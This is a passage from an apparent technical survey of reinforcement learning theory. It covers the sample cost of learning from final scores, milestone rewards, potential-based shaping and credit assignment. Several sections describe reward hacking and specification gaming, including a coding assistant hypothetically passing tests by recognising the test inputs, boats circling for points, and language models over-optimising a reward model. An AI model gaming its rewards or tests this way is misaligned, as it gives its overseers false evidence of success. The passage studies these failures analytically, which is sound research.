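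$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of past attempts and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward models, one of which must be correct. The sign $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. For a given error $\varepsilon$, the required number of attempts is proportional to $H^3 C_{sa}/\varepsilon^2$, so it grows polynomially with episode length.

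The hard part of the proof is showing that errors that cancel in the old attempts also cancel under a new policy. A reward model might overestimate one step by 0.3 and underestimate another by 0.3, yet still predict every old total correctly. A new policy could combine the overestimated step with a different one, and the predicted total could then be wrong.

Jia and colleagues rule this out with their change of trajectory measure lemma. Consider a state in the middle of the episode that many of the old policy's attempts passed through. What happens after this state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so the old policy combines every route in with every route out. If the model's error were +0.3 on some routes in and −0.3 on others, the error on any one route out couldn't cancel both, and some totals would be wrong. A model that gets nearly all the totals right must therefore make almost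 the same error on every route in and almost the opposite error on every route out. These errors still nearly cancel when a new policy combines the routes differently, so the model's totals stay nearly right.

Rarely visited states can be exceptions, but $C_{sa}$ limits how often the new policy reaches them. If $f(\tau)$ is the model's error on the total of episode $\tau$, the lemma states that, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

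$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big] \lesssim H^3\, C_{sa}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]$$

The reward model doesn't have to identify which step earned the reward. If it overestimated every option at step 1 by 0.3 and underestimated every option at step 2 by the same amount, it would still rank the policies correctly.

The lemma depends on many routes leading to the same state. When a language model's state is all the text so far, only one route leads to each state, and, as Jia and colleagues point out, step coverage becomes essentially the same as coverage of whole episodes. In the ten-step example, $C_{sa}$ would rise from 2 to 1,024. Step rewards would not remove this problem, because offline methods that use them also need good coverage. The theorem still compares the two kinds of feedback, but it no longer guarantees that an agent can learn from either in a reasonable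 number of attempts.

### When the agent collects its own data

An agent that explores can improve its coverage by trying new actions. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, replaced coverage with coverability, written $C_{\text{cov}}$. This is the coverage that the best possible dataset would give for every policy the agent might consider. If the total is at most 1, their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about

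$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $d$ measures the complexity of the functions it uses to represent rewards and values. The comparable result for step rewards is smaller by a factor of about $H$.

Their algorithm has to learn rewards and values together. If it first fitted a reward model to the totals and then explored as though that model were correct, it could keep trying policies that produced no useful new information and, in the worst case, never find a good one. The offline method of Jia and colleagues avoids this problem because its data already contain the information it needs.

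Chen and colleagues also found problems in which learning from totals takes exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards. Each episode has only two steps, and the agent knows how its actions change the state. With step rewards, the agent needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, where $d$ is the number of unknown reward parameters. With totals alone, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with $d$, even when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

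The problems are as hard as a known puzzle in which the agent has to find a hidden direction in $d$-dimensional space. The total reward is flat until the agent's guess is close to the right direction, and the share of directions close enough shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. The reward for the first step could rise steadily as the guess improved, while the reward for the second step cancelled this rise. If the agent saw both rewards, it could use the first to improve its guess, but with only their sum it would have to search almost at random.

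### How much information a single label loses

Polynomial growth can still mean that learning takes a lot of data in practice. For learning from fixed data, Ren and Xie (2026) give an algorithm in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that needs about $H^4 C_{sa}/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. They assume that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the label at the end is a number between 0 and $H$ that equals the total reward on average. The algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it favours policies that look good even under unfavourable readings of the data, so the data only have to cover the best policy.

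They also proved that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. Their hard example is a chain with one state at each step and two actions, where $C_{sa}$ is at most 2 and every transition is predictable. Earlier work had shown that some offline problems need at least $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ attempts with step rewards, so Ren and Xie concluded that having only one label per attempt adds a factor of $H$. A 100-step task would then need 100 times as many attempts.

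A rough calculation shows where this comes from. Suppose one action is better by $\varepsilon/H$ at each step of such a chain, so that choosing wrongly every time lowers the expected total reward by $\varepsilon$. The number of attempts needed to detect the difference is proportional to the variance of the feedback divided by $(\varepsilon/H)^2$. A step reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, which gives about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. A label between 0 and $H$ can have a variance proportional to $H^2$, which gives $H^4/\varepsilon^2$. If the label contained only the independent noise of the separate steps, its variance would be proportional to $H$, and $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ attempts would be enough. The number of extra attempts therefore depends largely on how noisy the label is.

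Ren and Xie obtained nearly the same result, with larger constants, when people only say which of two complete attempts they prefer. But when an attempt succeeds only if every step does, an offline learner can need at least $2^{H-2}$ attempts to get within 1/8 of the best success rate, even with predictable transitions and $C_{sa}$ of at most 2. That is 256 attempts for ten steps and about 268 million for 30. If exactly one of the two actions is right at each step, one attempt with step rewards would reveal the whole solution.

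Learning is easier with other ways of combining step rewards into a final score. Ren and Xie show that the number of attempts needed stays polynomial if different step rewards produce clearly different final scores, and if those differences remain when the algorithm works backwards through the episode to calculate values.

### Why the results don't contradict each other

| Result | Data | Final score | Cost of seeing only the final score |
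|---|---|---|---|
| Lancewicki and Mansour | Agent explores, known transitions | Sum of step rewards | $H$ times the regret |
| Jia and colleagues | Fixed, with good step coverage | Sum of step rewards | At most polynomial in $H$ |
| Chen and colleagues | Agent explores, low coverability | Sum of step rewards | About $H$ times as many episodes |
| Chen and colleagues | Agent explores, too many actions to cover | Sum of step rewards | Exponential in $d$ |
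| Ren and Xie | Fixed, with good step coverage | Sum of step rewards | About $H$ times as many attempts in the worst case |
| Ren and Xie | Fixed, with good step coverage | 1 only if every step succeeds | Exponential in $H$ |

The powers of $H$ in the formulas aren't directly comparable, because Jia and colleagues scale the total reward to at most 1 and Ren and Xie let it reach $H$. The large differences come from the assumptions. The amount of data needed stays polynomial when the score is a sum of step rewards and the data can cover the relevant states and actions. In Chen and colleagues' example, where the amount needed is exponential, the score is still a sum, but there are too many actions to cover. If there were only a few, the agent could try them all.

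In Ren and Xie's exponential example, the data cover every step, but the score isn't a sum of per-step rewards. It becomes one if the state also records whether the agent has made a mistake, because the reward can then be 1 at the last step if the agent has made none, and 0 otherwise. But if the past attempts chose actions at random, only one in $2^H$ reached the end without a mistake, so $C_{sa}$ becomes exponential and the difficulty now comes from the coverage instead of the score.

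The same calculation shows why a pass-or-fail test can work for a competent agent. The coding assistant with a 90% chance of getting each step right passes 35% of ten-step repairs, so $C_{sa}$ for a policy that never makes a mistake is 1 / 0.35, or about 2.9. For 100-step repairs it is about 38,000. The exponential bound assumes data from a policy that almost never succeeds, so how much it matters in practice depends on the starting policy and the length of the task.

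### What the theory leaves out

Most of these results concern the number of episodes needed more than the computing time. The version of Efroni and colleagues' method with the best regret bound must solve a generally intractable optimisation problem. Their practical version needs on the order of $(SA)^3$ calculations per episode, or $10^{12}$ for 1,000 states and ten actions. Chen and colleagues' main algorithm also requires a difficult optimisation, although they give a simpler one for problems with predictable transitions. Chatterji and colleagues needed extra assumptions about the features and how easily the agent can explore them to guarantee an efficient algorithm.

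The theorems also assume that the final score is right on average, so they don't cover flawed tests, such as one that the assistant can pass by recognising the test inputs. They likewise assume that the step rewards are the true components of the same total. The bounds don't account for the mistakes of a real process reward model, which could cancel the statistical advantage of seeing each step, or for the possibility that it may apply a standard that the final score lacks.

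GRPO and PPO also differ from the algorithms in the proofs because they neither search for step rewards that explain all past totals nor deliberately try actions whose value is uncertain. Efroni and colleagues note that a basic policy-gradient method can learn directly from totals, but may need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $H$ when exploration is hard. They conjecture that an exploration bonus would fix this.

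Jia and colleagues conclude that if models trained with step rewards do better in experiments, this is probably because of the algorithms rather than a basic lack of information in the final score. Their theorem supports this when its coverage condition holds and needing more data by a polynomial factor is acceptable. Neither is certain for a language model that learns from 100-turn attempts. Even if the final scores contain enough information in principle, a model trained using GRPO on a few thousand attempts may still learn faster from good step rewards.

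## When do rewards for intermediate results distort what the agent learns?

The theory in the last section assumed that step rewards are the true parts of the final score. Designers who write step rewards by hand rarely know those parts, so they usually reward milestones, events that tend to come before success, such as grasping an object or reproducing a bug. An agent rewarded for a milestone may find an easier way to reach it, or may collect more reward by repeating it than by finishing the task.

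In an earlier example, the coding assistant's attempts succeeded 60% of the time after it wrote a small test that reproduced the bug, and 10% of the time otherwise. A designer seeing this might give a bonus for every new test that fails on the current program. But the assistant can also get the bonus by writing a test that requires 1 to equal 2, which always fails and reveals nothing about the bug. The assistant rarely wrote such tests before it was trained on the bonus, so a failing test was a good sign that it had understood the problem. After this training, the 60% success rate may no longer hold.

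The distortion caused by rewarding milestones is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the law's popular form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The paper's example is an exam, which measures knowledge fairly well until students have a strong enough incentive to cheat. A milestone is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Its correlation with success was observed in the policies that produced the data, and may not hold for the new policies that training finds as it seeks higher proxy scores.

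Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning uses chess to illustrate the danger. A program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

### Milestones that pay again and again

Suppose an agent starts at a milestone. It can reach the finish in four steps, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or it can take a four-step loop back to the milestone, which earns a reward of 1. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, and there is no discounting.

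| Behaviour | Milestone reward | Finishing reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the finish | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Loop for all 100 steps | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Loop 24 times, then finish | 24 | 10 | 34 |

Looping earns two and a half times as much as finishing. An agent that can count its steps earns even more by looping until the last moment and then finishing. With the bonus reduced to 0.3, endless looping earns only 7.5, but 24 loops followed by the finish still earn 17.2. Unless delay is penalized, any positive bonus gives this agent a reason to put off finishing.

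Discounting reduces the value of delayed rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to the finish is worth about 7.3 at the start and looping about 2.1, so the agent finishes. With a factor of 0.99, finishing is worth 9.7 and looping 15.6, so the agent loops. Karwowski and colleagues also found that proxies did less harm to myopic agents in their simulations. But a low discount factor helps here only because the finish is as close as the next bonus. If the finish were 40 steps away, a factor of 0.9 would reduce its value to about 0.16, and the agent would loop.

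Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, encountered such a loop when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, according to their account quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Each lap brings the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer to a distant goal and then the same distance back, so the agent collected the reward for approaching on every lap without getting closer overall.

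OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The game does not directly reward progress around the course, but OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each pass to catch them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

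A soccer robot that got a reward for touching the ball learned to stay beside it and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that are not potential-based.

### Milestones that are costly to leave

An agent can also get stuck at a milestone even when finishing the task would earn more reward. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. When the arm was rewarded only for stacked bricks, it did not learn the task, because random movements almost never produce a stack. The researchers therefore added rewards for earlier stages, and the arm collected a stage's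 reward at every step it spent there.

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving the fingers toward the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as they get closer |
| Holding the first brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carrying it toward the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as it gets closer |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

When Popov and colleagues added a reward only for grasping the brick, the robot arm learned to grasp it, but slowly. When they also rewarded reaching the brick, the arm learned to grasp much sooner but still did not learn to stack. It learned the whole task only when they also rewarded it for carrying the brick toward the second brick.

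A robot arm learning to stack bricks failed in several unexpected ways while its intermediate rewards were being designed. In one case, it grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because stacking would have meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

An arm that is bad at stacking can earn more reward by just holding the brick. Suppose 100 steps remain and holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, or 25 in total. Suppose also that stacking takes ten steps without reward and then earns 1 per step for the other 90, but a failed attempt drops the brick and earns nothing. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it earns $90p$ on average, which is more than holding on only if $p$ is above about 28%. An arm that has rarely stacked a brick is far below that, so attempts lower its average reward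 and training makes them less likely, even though a skilled arm would earn up to 90.

The carrying reward makes holding on to the brick even more rewarding, at up to 0.5 per step, yet the arm solved the task only with this reward. It probably helped because it led the arm to bring the brick to where a small movement was enough to complete the stack. A milestone reward can therefore be useful even when it increases the reward the agent gives up by moving on, if it also makes the next stage much easier to reach by chance.

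Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without milestone rewards. They started practice episodes at random points along the attempts of an already trained controller, so the arm was sometimes only a few steps from success. With a reward only for stacking, every training run produced a robust policy within 1 million steps. With milestone rewards and ordinary starting positions, learning the task reliably took up to 10 million steps. Starting closer to the goal doesn't change the reward, so it cannot teach the arm to prefer a milestone to stacking. However, this method requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do at least part of the task, and the designer must be able to start an episode from any chosen point.

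### Bonuses that the agent has to pay back

Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to a short chain of states. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If nothing stops it, it can eventually collect more than 100 this way. The solution is to subtract 3 for every step back, so that going forward and back gives a total of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

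The potential-based shaping described earlier applies this to any problem, because each move from $s$ to $s'$ earns only the change in potential, $F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Ng and colleagues proved that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

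$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and does not change how the policies rank. The same result holds when episodes never end, if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

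In the milestone example, let the potential be 1 at the milestone and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting. Leaving the milestone now gives a reward of −1 and returning gives +1, so a loop adds nothing. Over the whole episode, shaping adds −1 to every policy's total reward. Looping for all 100 steps gives a total of −1, and going straight to the finish gives 9. Looping 24 times before finishing also gives 9, so the agent no longer gains anything by waiting. These totals differ by the same amounts as they would if only finishing were rewarded.

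The sum also shows that shaping preserves near-optimal policies, as Klassen notes. If a policy's expected return is 0.5 below the best possible, it is still 0.5 below the best after shaping.

This potential is safe but not very helpful, because the agent also pays 1 when it leaves the milestone for the finish. A better one stays high after the agent has passed the milestone. Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which an agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal square. The potential was

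$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals the agent has completed and $t$ is an estimate of how many steps it would take to go directly to the goal square, without collecting the flags. If $t$ is 20, each flag raises the potential by 4. The state records which flags the agent has collected, so it cannot collect the same one twice.

A simpler fix is to give an ordinary milestone bonus only once per episode. This stops the loop, but the bonus can still favour the wrong policy. Suppose the reward is 10 for finishing and 1 for the milestone. One route always passes the milestone and reaches the finish half the time, so its average reward is 1 + 5 = 6. Another avoids the milestone and reaches the finish 58% of the time, so its average reward is 5.8. The agent will choose the first route, even though it reaches the finish less often. This distortion is limited,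 because a single bonus of 1 can never outweigh a difference of more than ten percentage points in the chance of finishing.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but an agent with limited training may never reach that policy. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent that learns a value for each action makes the same updates whether the potential is used for shaping or added to the agent's initial values. The potential therefore works like an initial guess about which states are good.

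If a state's potential is a wrong guess about its value, the agent has to unlearn the guess. Suppose a dead end has a potential of 8. The agent gains 8 on entering it and loses 8 only when the episode ends there. The gain and loss cancel, but an agent that learns from one step at a time may need many visits before the loss affects its choice to enter. If training stops before then, the agent will still head for the dead end.

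A good potential can make learning much faster. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain this speedup through what they call the reward horizon, which focuses exploration on a critical part of the problem. A potential that rises only near the goal helps little early in training, because the agent will rarely get that far.

Intermediate rewards also need careful handling at the end of an episode, especially when a time limit cuts it off. Suppose the agent is next to the finish, in a state with a potential of 8. Its next move has a 70% chance of finishing, which earns 10, and otherwise ends the episode with no reward. The potential is 0 at the start and after either result, so the intermediate rewards cancel out and taking the risk earns 7 on average. If the agent can wait until the time limit and keep the 8, waiting is better. Subtracting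 the 8 at the time limit reduces the total for waiting to 0, so the agent takes the risk.

Potential-based shaping also preserves any flaws in the reward it starts from. If the coding assistant can pass its final test by recognising the test inputs, that will remain the best policy under any potential. In CoastRunners, replacing the points for targets with potential-based rewards would have stopped the boat from accumulating reward by circling. But without a separate reward for finishing, racing would have earned the boat no more than any other behaviour.

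### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can safely optimise any proxy reward, whether or not it involves milestones. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected true return of a policy and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its expected proxy return. They call the proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. A proxy is therefore hackable if there are two policies for which

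$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi)$$

Almost every proxy fails this test if the agent can choose any policy, including those that pick actions at random with adjustable probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem for any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that some policy can change slightly in any direction and stay in the set. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

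Expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, and when two linear functions increase in different directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other. For example, suppose the true return is $10p$, where $p$ is the chance of finishing, and the proxy is $10p + m$, where $m$ is the average number of rewarded milestones. If the agent can lower $p$ by 0.01 while raising $m$ by 0.2, the true return falls by 0.1 and the proxy rises by 0.1. A smaller milestone bonus only means that $m$ must rise more to make up for the same fall in $p$.

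The theorem may not apply directly to a language model, which has far too few parameters to adjust its behaviour separately for every possible text. But a similar argument applies to small changes in the parameters. If the gradients of the true and proxy returns point in different directions at some setting of the parameters, some small change from there will raise the proxy return and lower the true one.

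Safe proxies can exist when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a corrected version of Skalse and colleagues' second theorem, which guarantees a useful unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward, provided that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. For example, if three policies have true returns of 10, 6 and 0, a proxy that gives them 5, 5 and 0 never ranks a worse policy above a better one, although it can't distinguish the best policy from the second best.

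Unhackability is a strict standard, because a single pair of badly ranked policies is enough to violate it even if training would never visit either of them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It starts with a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and calls the proxy hackable if the best policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy:

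$$J(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose the reference policy finishes 30% of the time. If the milestone gives a reward on every visit and the agent can't count its steps, the best policy for the proxy loops forever and never finishes, so the proxy is hackable under both definitions. If the milestone gives a reward only once, the agent takes the route that finishes 50% of the time instead of the one that finishes 58% of the time. This proxy is still hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but not under Laidlaw and colleagues', because training on it improves on the reference policy. A designer who only wants an improvement could reasonably accept the second proxy.

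### Why training on a proxy can help and then harm

A bad proxy often looks good at first. Suppose the agent in the milestone example chooses one plan at the start of each episode and sticks to it. It finishes 10% of the time, loops 8% of the time and otherwise does nothing, so it earns an average of 1 point per episode from finishing and 2 from the milestone. Finishing earns 10 points and looping earns 25. Both are above the average total of 3, so training makes both more likely. The true return rises because the agent finishes more often, and the bonus seems to be working.

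Once the improving agent's average total passes 10, finishing has a negative advantage and training makes it less likely. When the agent no longer wastes any episodes, it can raise its average total only by replacing finishing with looping. Moving one percentage point of its episodes from finishing to looping subtracts 0.1 points from the average total and adds 0.25. The average total keeps rising toward 25, and the true return falls toward 0.

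Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. They represent each policy by how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a convex shape with flat faces, and each reward function defines a direction in which its return rises fastest. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction almost always increases the true return at the start. When the policy reaches the boundary of the shape, it can no longer move in that direction and has to follow the boundary, which may keep raising the proxy return while lowering the true return.

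In the example, the shape is a triangle whose corners represent doing nothing, always finishing and always looping. If the agent starts with 1 finishing point and 2 milestone points and both rise at the same rate, it reaches the edge at about 6.9 and 7.9 points. From there, the proxy's return rises along the edge toward the looping corner. A designer who stopped training at the edge would keep a true return of about 6.9. Karwowski and colleagues used this geometry to derive an early stopping method that provably avoids the fall in true return.

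They also tested how often this fall occurs. They generated grid worlds, tree-shaped problems and problems with random transitions, the largest with 512 states, and drew pairs of random reward functions. One function in each pair was the true reward, and mixtures of the two were the proxies, at increasing distances from it. They varied how strongly the agent optimised each proxy. Across 30,400 data points, the true return first rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

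That percentage depends on the choice of problems and rewards, so it does not estimate the risk of a milestone that a designer chooses. A designer's bonus reflects some knowledge of the task, unlike random rewards, but it can also contain a loop that random rewards would rarely produce. The result does show that the fall can occur without an unusual game or an obvious mistake.

### End-of-episode rewards can be bad proxies too

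A reward that measures the wrong thing still does so when it is given only at the end of the episode. If OpenAI had given the CoastRunners agent its total score once, at the end of the race, circling in the lagoon would still have earned 20% more than human players did. The agent might have taken longer to learn to circle, because a single total does not indicate which movements earned the points.

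A check of the final result can also leave out part of what the designer wants. In another of Popov and colleagues' failures, the arm got its grasping reward by flipping the brick over, because they had measured the brick's position from the wrong point. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to show how hard it is to specify an outcome. A rule that only requires the brick's bottom face to be high above the table allows the flip. A better rule would also require the top face to be above the bottom one and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Human evaluators can also misjudge the result. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that hovered between the camera and an object, so that it seemed to be grasping the object.

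Krakovna and colleagues warn that a better learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss, so an end-of-episode check that worked for one model may fail for its successor. A learned reward model can also be a bad proxy. Karwowski and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2023), who trained language models against a reward model and measured the results with a separate "gold standard" reward. Performance rose and then fell, though it fell less steeply with larger reward models and more training data.

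A pass-or-fail reward limits how much an agent can gain from a loophole. If a coding assistant honestly repairs 95% of programs, cheating on the test can raise its average reward from 0.95 to at most 1. A weaker assistant can gain more from a flawed test. If it repairs only 30% of programs but can always recognise the test inputs, cheating raises its average reward from 0.3 to 1. The milestone loop has no such limit, since an agent that could finish every time for a reward of 10 gets 25 by looping.

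## How can the result of an episode be shared out among its steps?

Suppose a coding assistant repairs a program in three steps and passes the final test. The estimated chance of passing is 0.5 before the first step, 0.6 after the first and 0.3 after the second. If each step's credit is the change in this estimate, and passing counts as 1, the credits are +0.1, −0.3 and +0.7.

The credits add up to 0.5, the result minus the starting estimate, because the estimates in between cancel, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping. The second step gets negative credit even though the episode succeeded, whereas GRPO would have given all three steps the same positive credit.

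The shares can be wrong even when their total is correct. If the real chance of passing after the second step was 0.7, that step should have received +0.1 and the third +0.3, but the total would still be 0.5. The accuracy of the shares depends on the estimated chances of passing, and the methods below differ mainly in how they get those estimates.

### Learning to predict the result

PPO gets its estimates from a value network, which can be trained by moving each estimate toward the final result. Temporal-difference learning instead moves each estimate toward the next one, so it can learn before the episode ends. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would change the three estimates in the example from 0.5 to 0.51, from 0.6 to 0.57 and from 0.3 to 0.37. The success directly raises only the last estimate, and its effect reaches the earlier ones over further episodes.

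The difference between neighbouring estimates, plus any reward for the step, is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, gives each step its own error and a shrinking share of the later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

With no discounting, the setting of $\lambda$ changes the credits in the example considerably.

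| $\lambda$ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | −0.30 | +0.70 |
| 0.5 | +0.13 | +0.05 | +0.70 |
| 0.95 | +0.45 | +0.37 | +0.70 |
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.70 |

The second step's credit is no longer negative once $\lambda$ is above about 0.43. At $\lambda = 1$, each step's credit is the final result minus the estimate before that step. Wrong estimates then cause no systematic error, but the luck of all later steps still affects the credit. At $\lambda = 0$, that luck no longer affects the credits, but they are only as accurate as the estimates.

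A value network's estimates can be poor for language models. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) checked PPO's value network on competition mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model. They had the model finish each partial solution 256 times and treated the average result as the true value. For most of training, the network was close to chance at identifying the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same point. Its errors were larger later in a solution, perhaps because early steps look like the training data and later ones vary more.

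The same network's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variation in returns, a good result by this standard measure. But a network can score well by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't tell which of two next steps is better, which it must do to assign credit. The value network also takes a lot of memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the network and its optimiser use 112 GB.

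### Looking back from the result

RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns the prediction of the result into a new set of rewards. As Zhang describes it, a sequence model learns to predict the return from the part of the episode so far, and each step receives the change in the prediction:

$$c_t = \hat R(s_{0:t}) - \hat R(s_{0:t-1})$$

If the predicted chance of a successful repair rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when the assistant opens the right file, that turn gets +0.5 immediately, and the agent no longer has to connect it with a test many turns later. The method needs an extra model but no extra attempts. If the last prediction is 0.9 and the repair passes, the algorithm has to assign the remaining 0.1 somewhere to keep the total correct.

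A prediction can also rise for reasons unrelated to the agent's choice. If the assistant opens a bug report and finds that the bug is trivial, the predicted chance of success jumps, even though opening the report did not make the bug easier. This luck averages out over many attempts, because some reports reveal hard bugs, but it can't be distinguished from skill in a single attempt. Methods that use the change in a value estimate have the same weakness whenever a tool's response is unpredictable.

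Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts from the known result and asks how likely each earlier action is in light of it. For a pass-or-fail result, let $h(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that the attempt later passed. By Bayes' rule, the advantage is

$$A(s,a) = V(s)\left(\frac{h(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

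In the earlier example where the coding assistant succeeded in 40% of its attempts, it wrote a small test in 60% of all attempts and 90% of the successful ones. The formula gives an advantage of 0.4 × (0.9/0.6 − 1) = +0.2, the same as before. An action that is as common in successful attempts as in all attempts gets no credit, which is appropriate for a routine first move such as listing the files.

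$h$ is hard to estimate because a language model agent rarely reaches exactly the same state twice. A second model usually has to estimate the probabilities, and its errors cause errors in the credit each step receives. Zhang's survey includes HCAPO, a 2026 method that applies the idea to language model agents by having a model reassess each step after the result is known.

### Restarting from the middle

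A more direct way to measure a step's value is to have the model finish the solution several times from that step, as Math-Shepherd and VinePPO do. Math-Shepherd samples these continuations in advance and trains a process reward model on the resulting labels, so scoring a new step takes little compute. But the labels reflect how well an earlier policy could finish from each step, and the policy being trained may soon succeed where the earlier one failed.

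VinePPO samples from the current policy throughout training. With $K$ continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ from state $s_t$, it estimates the value and the advantage as follows:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

All the tokens in a reasoning step get the same advantage, so continuations don't have to be sampled at every token. Kazemnejad and colleagues normally used nine continuations per estimate. If the true chance of success is 50%, the standard error is about 0.17 for one such estimate and about 0.24 for the difference between two. A step that raises the chance by 0.2 will therefore often appear to lower it. But the estimates have no systematic error, so the mistakes cancel over many attempts. Accuracy improved as the number of continuations rose from one to three to nine.

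Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, and VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in every case. Each method got 64 attempts per question, but VinePPO's continuations did not count toward that number, so training time is the fairer comparison. A round of VinePPO training took up to twice as long as a round of PPO with the larger model and up to five times as long with the smaller one. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy sooner than PPO did. PPO took about 1.5 times as long with the larger model and about three times as long with the smaller one. The researchers tuned the other settings for PPO and changed only the advantage estimates, so the comparison isolates the effect of better credit assignment unusually well.

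On hard problems, sampling runs into the same difficulty as GRPO's groups. If the policy succeeds from a given point 1% of the time, all nine continuations will fail about 91% of the time. When they all fail both before and after a step, both estimated values are zero and the step gets no credit, even if it was a real advance.

### Measuring progress with a different policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, got around this by having another policy, which they call the prover, finish the solutions. A step earns credit if it raises the prover's chance of success. They add this credit to the step's ordinary value under the policy $\pi$ in training:

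$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

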